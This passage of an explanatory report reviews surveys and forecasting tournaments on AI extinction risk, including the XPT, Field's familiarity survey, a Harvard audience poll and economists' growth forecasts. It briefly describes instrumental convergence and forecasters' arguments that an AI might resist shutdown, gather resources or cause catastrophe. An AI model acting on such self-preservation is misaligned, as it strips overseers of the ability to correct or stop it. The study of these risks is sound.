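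This makes the direction of the bias less clear. The median would probably have been lower with more academics and higher with more people from MIRI or PauseAI. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms and don't expect AGI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Judging from the exchange, the guests' risk estimates were probably well above the average AI researcher's and somewhere in the middle of the range for people who work on extinction risk.

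An older survey of several groups of AI experts, conducted by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom between 2012 and 2014, shows a similar pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

Müller and Bostrom also sought the views of people who had not answered their survey. One of them, a keynote speaker at a conference on the philosophy of AI, had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three responded, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean for their group. This sample is too small to settle much, especially as the other 25 still refused, but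 the check did not support the idea that sceptics about timelines had stayed away.

### What specialists may know

Specialists who entered the field because they already feared AI risk are not necessarily wrong in their estimates. They may still know more about the risk than people outside the field.

Someone can be skilled at training AI models without ever having studied what a system much more capable than people would do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who makes the comparison that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Specialists have spent years on the arguments and the objections to them, whereas many conference authors first consider the question when they fill in a questionnaire. If the specialists are right, averaging thousands of first impressions won't correct the error, because all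 the respondents have missed the same thing.

This argument can also answer much of the objection about self-selection. If the case for a high risk is sound, people who examine it will become worried and go to work on the problem. The field would then fill up with pessimists because they had understood the risk, and discounting their estimates for self-selection would mean ignoring the people who had studied it most closely.

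But the specialists' own answers are a reason not to defer to them too much. Knowledge usually narrows disagreement, yet their estimates range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. When Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked respondents how confident they were in their estimates of how an AI catastrophe would happen, the median answer was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Specialists also have no series of past AI catastrophes to learn from, as engineers learn from bridges that collapse. Nor do specialists always give high estimates. The AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a median of 3%.

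### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field ran a survey to test whether people familiar with AI safety ideas worry more about AI risk. Field emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a response rate of about 10%. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, and around 100 were doctoral students in machine learning. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the project.

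Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate steps. For example, an AI that books flights and an AI that proves theorems can both do more if they stay switched on and have more computing power, so both have a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even though nobody gave them those aims. If this is right, an AI could be dangerous without having a hostile goal, though someone unfamiliar with the argument might reasonably assume that an AI with a harmless goal is safe.

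Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents could accept the idea without knowing the term, since about 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

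Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

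A correlation of −0.23 is weak, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Much of it might also come from the safety researchers, who were 9% of the sample. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, which is a plausible guess, their presence alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference among the other respondents.

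A larger sample would give a more precise correlation but still wouldn't show what caused it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning students, 200 are worried about AI. Of these, 120 go on to read the safety literature, as do 80 of the other 800. Even if reading changed nobody's mind, a survey would find that 60% of readers are worried, compared with 10% of non-readers.

In a second hypothetical class of 1,000 students, only 10% are worried at first, and a teacher picks 200 students at random to read the literature. Reading persuades many of them, so 120 of the 200 end up worried, while 80 of the other 800 were worried all along. The survey results would be identical to those from the class in which reading persuaded nobody. Field's correlation is compatible with either explanation, or with a third in which some other trait, such as a taste for philosophical argument, leads people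 both to read about AI risk and to fear it.

Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time or randomly assigning what people learn. Field ran a small randomized test. Each respondent read one of four short passages: three warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and each spent less than five minutes reading, so the result is weak evidence of what years of study would do.

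In a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for one scenario since their first year in the field. In that scenario, a single AI with hostile goals rapidly becomes capable of dominating the world. This is some evidence against the view that people become steadily more alarmed as they study AI risk. It is weaker evidence that their estimates of total risk fell, because some respondents may have moved that probability to other kinds of AI catastrophe.

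### An audience at Harvard

People can give high estimates of AI risk without years in the field. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the talk. About 180 people came, mostly through publicity to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, and 89 answered both times. About half worked outside academia, and only 11% called themselves experts on the arguments about AI risk.

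The question came from ESPAI, where the median answer was 5%. Before the talk, the Harvard audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, and its mean was about 50%.

Some of the gap comes from changes that Kestin and Soares made. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which rules out government intervention, and they offered seven bands instead of a blank space. More than two years of AI progress had also passed. But these changes seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference on their own. The audience members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median was about twice that of the summit's specialists, though the summit had asked a different question.

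Attendees' prior familiarity with the arguments did not predict their estimates before the talk. Newcomers were about as worried as self-described experts, so knowledge can't explain the high numbers in this group. But differences in why people attended can hide a link that exists in the wider population. Someone who had barely heard of AI risk probably needed some existing worry to come at all, whereas an expert might have come out of professional interest.

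The audience answered again after a talk, a moderated conversation and questions, which took about an hour in total. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Hearing the case for the first time can evidently make people more worried, which supports the idea that learning plays some part in specialists' concern. But some newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. He is also one of the most pessimistic people in the field, and a persuasive case could have raised their estimates even if it were wrong.

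## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The surveys of machine learning researchers and alignment specialists were worded differently and run in different years, so their medians are hard to compare. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked subject experts and superforecasters the same questions over the same months, so the two groups' disagreement can't be due to wording or date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and many participants might answer differently today.

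In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, describes how the project began. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the risks to humanity. People were quoting these numbers widely, although they were one man's judgement on half a dozen fields. Karger and Philip Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group and applied for a grant in 2021 to collect them.

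The XPT's organisers knew that an ordinary forecasting tournament was poorly suited to existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field, and that it is hard to find anything measurable today that can stand in for the long-run outcome. Much of the XPT's unusual design was an attempt to work around these problems.

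### Recruiting the two groups

The 89 superforecasters came from a pool identified in Tetlock's earlier research, which used questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The organisers wrote personally to many people in the pool and advertised on the forum where superforecasters coordinate. Three replied that they didn't think the risks were real and would rather spend their time on something else. Others may have thought the same without saying so, so the superforecasters who took part were perhaps a little more worried about the risks than superforecasters in general.

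The organisers recruited the 80 experts less systematically. They contacted existential risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, asked their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted them by publications and work history and offered places to those with the most expertise. According to the full report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks* by Karger and colleagues (2023), the final group had 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate change, and 15 who studied long-run risks to humanity. AI experts got the most places because the tournament had more questions about AI than about any other risk.

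Karger called the result "a convenience sample", meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to take part. He contrasted it with ESPAI, which starts from a defined list of conference authors. Critics of ESPAI can therefore point to the 85% who didn't reply. The XPT has no known response rate, because nobody knows how many AI experts saw an advertisement for it and ignored it.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is a loose measure of ties to the movement, since someone can go to one meetup out of curiosity, but a difference that large could well have affected the results. About 44% of the experts, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, also said they had worked directly on causes related to existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year.

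Ties to the movement could account for a good deal of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters, but accounting for all of it takes fairly extreme assumptions. Suppose that 42% of the AI experts had ties, as in the whole expert group, and that those without ties answered exactly like superforecasters, whose median for AI extinction was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, so half of them answered 3% or more. Even if every expert with ties did so, about one in seven of the others would have had to as well. If only 80% of those with ties did, more than a quarter of the others would have had to.

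A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a different kind of selection. Superforecasters already see themselves as people who enter forecasting tournaments, but spending months debating existential risk with strangers is a much more unusual choice for a busy professor. Professors who do so may be unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison. If they also gave high estimates, the experts' estimates would be explained more by the kind of person who signs up than by knowledge of AI.

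Karger raised the opposite possibility, that the most alarmed experts had skipped the tournament because they preferred to work on reducing the risks. He wasn't very concerned, because the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier expert surveys. But those surveys may share the same bias, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

### How the tournament worked

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some of which ran to three pages. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Everyone had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI experiment.

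Forecasting had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words.

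For the shorter-run questions, FRI set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A small bonus promised for 2100 would not motivate anyone in 2022, so for the distant questions FRI used "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for predicting what another group will answer. Each participant gave a personal forecast, then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

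Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting a careful group's answer. That answer should be near the truth, so they have a reason to think hard about the question itself. Karger and his collaborators had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for being right, and a third were paid for matching superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group.

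For the long-run forecasts, FRI based payments on participants' predictions of other people's answers. It paid nothing for participants' own beliefs, which the published medians mainly use. The forecasts were therefore only indirectly incentivised, though Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes them simply as incentivised.

People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give low estimates of risk. In the top fifth by this measure, called the reciprocal score, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts, so the gap between the groups shrank to less than a factor of three. Five experts are too few to support a strong conclusion. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking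 to for years, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well.

### Estimates of AI risk

Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI at all three dates:

| Event | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
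| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed proportionally much more about the near future than about the century as a whole. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. Most reports of the XPT quote only the 2100 estimates, in the last column. Superforecasters put nearly all of their risk after 2050, while the experts put more than a third of theirs before then.

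The groups disagreed less about how likely an AI catastrophe was to cause extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast puts that probability at roughly 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, though medians don't divide exactly. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity.

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Their median estimates were a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger at first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the experts. But the public's estimates depended enormously on the format of the question, so their resemblance to the experts' may mean very little.

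With only 29 AI experts, chance could have shifted their median, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. If the experts were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for that population's median would run from about the 9th-lowest answer to the 21st. A reader of FRI's announcement compared the 95% intervals for extinction from all causes and found that the top of the range was about twice the bottom for superforecasters and three times the bottom for most of the experts, while the medians differed by a factor of six.

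### The arguments on each side

Hadshar summarises the reasons the teams wrote down. People with low estimates doubted that an AI could kill nearly everyone even if it tried, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. Others expected people to defend themselves, regulators to intervene, or companies to refuse to hand critical systems to software they considered risky. Some also thought AI would help with defence and with safety research.

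People with high estimates answered that there were many ways to do it, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. They argued that it wouldn't need to be hostile to people, since it might act early to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need to live. They also expected competition to push companies and governments into giving AI more control, because the efficiency gains would be large.

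The argument about remote populations matters a lot under the XPT's definition of extinction. A disaster that left 50,000 survivors would not count, though most people would surely call it the end of civilisation. But the argument doesn't apply to the catastrophe question, and the experts' estimate on that question was still nearly six times the superforecasters'. So logistical doubts can explain only a small part of the disagreement.

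Karger warned that these summaries depended on the judgement of research assistants, who had to reduce more than a million words to a few pages. He also followed the debates as they happened and described an exchange that kept recurring. An expert would cite Ord's book to support a number, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all, and neither would get any further. Such an expert has read the arguments and thinks Ord weighed them well, while the superforecaster wants a record of past cases, which AI extinction doesn't have.

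### AI compared with other risks

If AI experts were exceptionally pessimistic, the gap on AI should be noticeably larger than the gaps on other subjects. The experts in the table below are specialists in the risk concerned, except in the rows for all causes, which cover every expert.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
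| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |

In percentage points, the measure FRI's announcement used, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. But for extinction risk, the ratio between the specialists' higher estimates and the superforecasters' was almost the same for nuclear war as for AI. The cause of the disagreement was therefore probably not specific to AI.

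The nuclear experts' estimate of 0.55% also counts against effective altruism as the main explanation. Ord, whose book is probably the movement's best-known source on these risks, put nuclear existential risk at only 0.1%, even though his estimate covers a slightly longer period and more outcomes than extinction. If the nuclear experts had been taking their numbers from the movement, their estimate should have been near his.

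The two groups agreed almost exactly on the risk from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, so Karger concluded that experts don't simply give high numbers for everything. Geologists and astronomers have long records of these events, which gave forecasters a rate to start from. For risks without such records, the two groups relied on different assumptions.

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. They gave it a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They rated engineered diseases far less likely than either, at 0.8% for a catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction. FRI asked about diseases in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that open discussion might give someone dangerous ideas. The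 superforecasters therefore answered those questions without months of debate with biologists.

Participants who gave a high estimate for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others too. Some may be pessimists, while others may believe that governments handle all new dangers badly or that advanced AI will make biological and nuclear weapons more dangerous. Karger thought it impossible to tell from the data whether the correlation reflected people's temperament or real connections between the risks.

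### Whether experts rate their own field's risk higher

Compared with superforecasters, AI experts were more worried about AI and nuclear experts were more worried about nuclear war. This comparison is a poor test of whether people exaggerate the importance of what they study, because the superforecasters were recruited from a different source and had done less work on existential risk of any kind.

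The experts in biology, nuclear war and climate change are a better comparison group. They answered the same advertisements as the AI experts and passed the same screening, so comparing their forecasts about AI with the AI experts' would hold recruitment roughly constant while discipline varied. Few studies of AI risk allow this comparison. However, the groups are small, with 33 people across the three fields, and their later answers weren't independent. Experts from every field worked on the same teams from the second stage onwards, and a climate scientist with no strong views on AI could reasonably have adopted a teammate's estimate.

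The estimates of extinction risk from all causes suggest that the pessimism extended beyond AI specialists. The experts' median was 6%, so if all 80 answered, about 40 gave a figure of 6% or more. If half of the 32 AI experts did so, then about 24 of the other 48 did too. Those 24 could include all 15 experts who studied existential risk in general, who had presumably chosen that field because they took the subject seriously. At least nine of the remaining 33 would still have had to answer 6% or more, compared with a superforecaster median of 1%.

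As with alignment specialists, experts could rate the risk from their own subject higher because they know more about it or because they chose a field that already frightened them. Comparing disciplines within one tournament isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Timelines and economic growth

The two groups were much closer on when advanced AI would arrive than on whether it would cause a disaster. The tournament defined advanced AI by a long list of capabilities. AI experts gave a median date of 2046, and superforecasters gave 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that experts forecast the largest AI experiment by 2024 would cost about $65 million, while superforecasters forecast $35 million.

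A gap of 12 or 14 years seems too small to explain an eightfold difference in risk over a century. A survey after the tournament tested this more directly by asking participants to assume that certain things would happen by 2070.

| Assumption | Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 | AI experts' median | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
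| Explosive economic growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The first row differs from the earlier medians because it includes only 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts from the tournament, while 23 experts answered the questions in the other two rows. AGI meant AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Explosive growth meant a year in which the world economy was more than 15% larger than in any previous year.

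Assuming AGI by 2070 narrowed the gap only slightly, which supports the view that timelines weren't the main disagreement. Assuming explosive economic growth narrowed it by about half, measured in log odds. In the tournament, the experts had given such growth a 25% chance before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%. Superforecasters seem to have expected that people would adopt very capable AI gradually and under regulation, as they had adopted earlier technologies. The experts more often expected AI to upend the economy. The groups could therefore agree that AI would write bestsellers by mid-century but disagree about how much it would change society.

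Twenty-three people are too few to settle the question, and the superforecasters' answers also fit together poorly. If AGI by 2070 brings a 1% chance of extinction and the overall chance is 0.225%, then the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be above about 22%. Yet their median date for advanced AI was 2060. The later survey defined AGI more strictly, which may account for most of the mismatch. A group's medians can also be inconsistent with each other even when each person's forecasts are consistent.

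Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had similar expectations for the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall by mid-2025.

### What months of discussion changed

Before participants saw each other's forecasts, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

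The superforecasters' median fell, which moved it away from the experts' higher median. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell more.

Karger was reluctant to attribute even the experts' change to persuasion. The change was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes that forecasts are independent, and the experts had spent months talking to one another. He also thought that growing attention to AI safety in the news might have reassured some of them. There was some narrowing on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but very little on the shorter-term questions.

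About 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considered this a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but less of one for the final medians. The 29 answers on AI extinction come from a group that started with 32 experts, so FRI seems to have kept the last forecasts of people who had stopped taking part. If so, someone who quit in July would count as unpersuaded by later arguments they never read. The experts' median might have moved further if everyone had stayed.

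Participants who commented on FRI's announcement criticized the discussions. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by the time it came. The same person felt no connection with teammates who were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. A third blamed fatigue, since the two groups met only after months of work and nobody had to post on the forum at that stage. This participant also wondered whether separate teams had encouraged tribal stubbornness.

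Karger accepted much of this. He had watched some excellent exchanges and others that reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions, recruit experts from a defined list and give the debates more structure. But he pointed out that anyone can say the participants in any study should have thought harder, and that the XPT had drawn more effort from its experts than earlier studies of these risks. For comparison, ESPAI's respondents spent about 16 minutes on their questionnaire.

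The poor discussions make it hard to tell why so few people changed their minds. They may have heard the other side's best arguments and found them unconvincing, or they may have just skimmed a few hasty notes from strangers late in a tiring project. The XPT is good evidence that experts and superforecasters disagreed widely in 2022 when they answered the same question, but it is fairly weak evidence that they would still have disagreed after a proper debate.

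The two groups did agree that AI should get the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only in the survey after the tournament, when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending on these risks. A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 260 can still think that too few people are working to prevent it.

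## Studies of economists, biosecurity experts and security experts

Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT disagreed about how much advanced AI would change the economy. Economists study how new technologies spread and affect growth, so their forecasts are directly relevant to this disagreement. Biosecurity and nuclear experts study two of the ways a catastrophe could happen. But hardly anyone has asked these specialists how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, and most of their published estimates are about smaller or different events.

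### Recruiting the economists

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations.

The organisers found economists through the author lists of papers on AI, growth and technological change, the speakers at events on AI and the economy, and the staff of the top 100 economics institutions. They also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists. Economists didn't need an interest in AI safety to be listed, so the recruitment differed greatly from that of an existential risk summit. It was also closer to the defined list that Karger said he would use in a future XPT.

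The organisers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147 (3%) finished the survey. They later removed 26 who did not meet the criteria. The survey took eight hours on average, so many people probably declined because of the time, even though it paid $100 an hour. Prominent economists were especially hard to recruit, making up 11% of the list but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample.

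Participants were also younger and more often European than the economists on the list. Karger and his team gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which changed the results very little. This adjustment can't correct for differences of opinion, so if economists who find AI exciting were more willing to spend a working day on the survey, their views are still over-represented.

### Forecasts of AI progress and growth

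Respondents read descriptions of three levels of AI capability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents estimated each scenario's probability, then forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario occurred.

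| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 (mean) | Annual US growth, 2045–2049 (median) | The same, if progress is rapid (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2030. Both groups answered the same questions in the same months, and the organisers recruited both mainly from lists of authors, speakers and staff. The comparison therefore comes close to separating the effect of discipline from that of recruitment.

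Economists and AI experts differed more in their forecasts of the consequences. With rapid progress, the median AI expert expected economic growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and a quarter of the AI experts expected 10% or more. The median economist expected 3.5%, and a quarter of the economists expected 4.5% or more. Both medians are well below the 15% that counted as explosive growth in the XPT's follow-up survey. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so most economists expected strong growth of a familiar kind, even with AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

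The economists' most common reason was that technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and computer chips. Superforecasters in the XPT had also made the argument about slow adoption.

Economists expected considerable disruption despite forecasting slow growth. Their median forecast under rapid AI progress was that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% today, and that the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth. Karger's team attributed roughly half of the fall in participation, about ten million jobs, to AI.

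Karger and colleagues point out that the survey displayed past data prominently, which could have drawn the forecasts too close to historical experience. The sample and date also mattered. Economists in LEAP, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in this study.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or its effects

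Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how capable AI will affect the economy. Cunningham had earlier concluded that such disputes were mainly about AI's capabilities. Karger's team tested this by dividing up the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of their spread around the average.

The team first analyzed each respondent's forecasts separately. On some questions, respondents gave a best guess, a low figure with a 10% chance that the outcome would be lower, and a high figure with a 10% chance that it would be higher. The team fitted a curve to these three numbers for the respondent's overall forecast and another for the rapid scenario. They then used the probability that the respondent gave to rapid progress to calculate what that person's answers implied for slow or moderate progress. They excluded forecasts that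 were mathematically inconsistent, up to about a fifth of the economists' forecasts on some questions.

Next they combined everyone's curves and split the total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Y is growth, R is the scenario (rapid or not), and I is the individual forecaster. The first term is each person's uncertainty about growth once they know the scenario. The second is the disagreement between people about growth in the same scenario. The third comes from the difference in average growth between the scenarios, and the team split it into each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen and the disagreement between people about how likely each scenario is.

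The paper's appendix gives an example with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. They roughly agree about the economics, so most of their disagreement is about AI. The first column of numbers below shows the result for these two forecasters, and the other two columns show the results for the real economists.

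| Source of variance | Imaginary pair, growth in 2030 | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

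In the real economists' growth forecasts, disagreement about the effects of AI was about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress. In their participation forecasts, it was about 200 times as large. Karger's team concluded that economists mainly disagree about AI's effects.

Economists still disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But most expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point, so trebling its probability would barely change their growth forecasts. In the imaginary pair, rapid progress raised growth by nearly five points on average, so the same kind of disagreement affected growth forecasts much more.

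Another limitation is that the method combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their disagreement about AI appears to be a disagreement about economics. This matters little, though, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. A rough calculation suggests that the difference accounts for one or two of the 16 percentage points. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted "rapid" differently, but the respondents' written explanations suggested that most had pictured something similar.

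Similarly, in the XPT, assuming AGI by 2070 did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates of extinction risk. In both studies, people who agreed about how capable AI would become could still disagree widely about its consequences.

Nearly 80% of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about growth in a given scenario, not from disagreement among them. The median of 2.5% therefore makes the economists look much more confident than they are.

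### Economists and extinction

Karger's team didn't ask for a probability of extinction, but some economists raised existential risk from AI themselves. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that they listed it, along with war and social collapse, among the extreme outcomes that could affect growth.

The growth forecasts offer weak, indirect evidence. For the late 2040s with rapid progress, the median economist thought there was a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% a year. The median AI expert's equivalent figure was 2.3%. Someone who thought that rapid progress had a 25% chance of killing everyone by then couldn't consistently give such an answer, unless they had left out futures with no economy to measure, as many respondents may well have done in a survey about GDP.

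The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of leading economists. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), published on 25 September, began with the Anthropic employees' warnings and p(doom), then turned to "plenty of other AI-related risks". It discussed overvalued shares, circular financing, and the danger to the whole economy if an investment boom of around $800 billion a year went wrong. The Center had asked its experts how worrying this boom was. Economists' discipline therefore affects which risks pollsters ask them about, as well as how they answer. Someone who read only such polls might think economists were unconcerned about extinction, even though they had not been asked about it.

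There doesn't appear to be any published poll of economists alone on the probability that AI will cause extinction or catastrophe. Karger and colleagues mention none in their review of earlier surveys. LEAP has put a catastrophe question to a panel that includes economists along with several other professions. The economists' low growth forecasts don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, since a person can expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and still worry that someone will use it to make a weapon.

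### Biosecurity experts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that chance would change if language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) reached various abilities.

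The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium in engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. About 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, 24% only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory work. People who attend a workshop on AI and biosecurity probably already think the combination is worth worrying about, but the laboratory scientists had less reason to.

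| Assumption | Experts' median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
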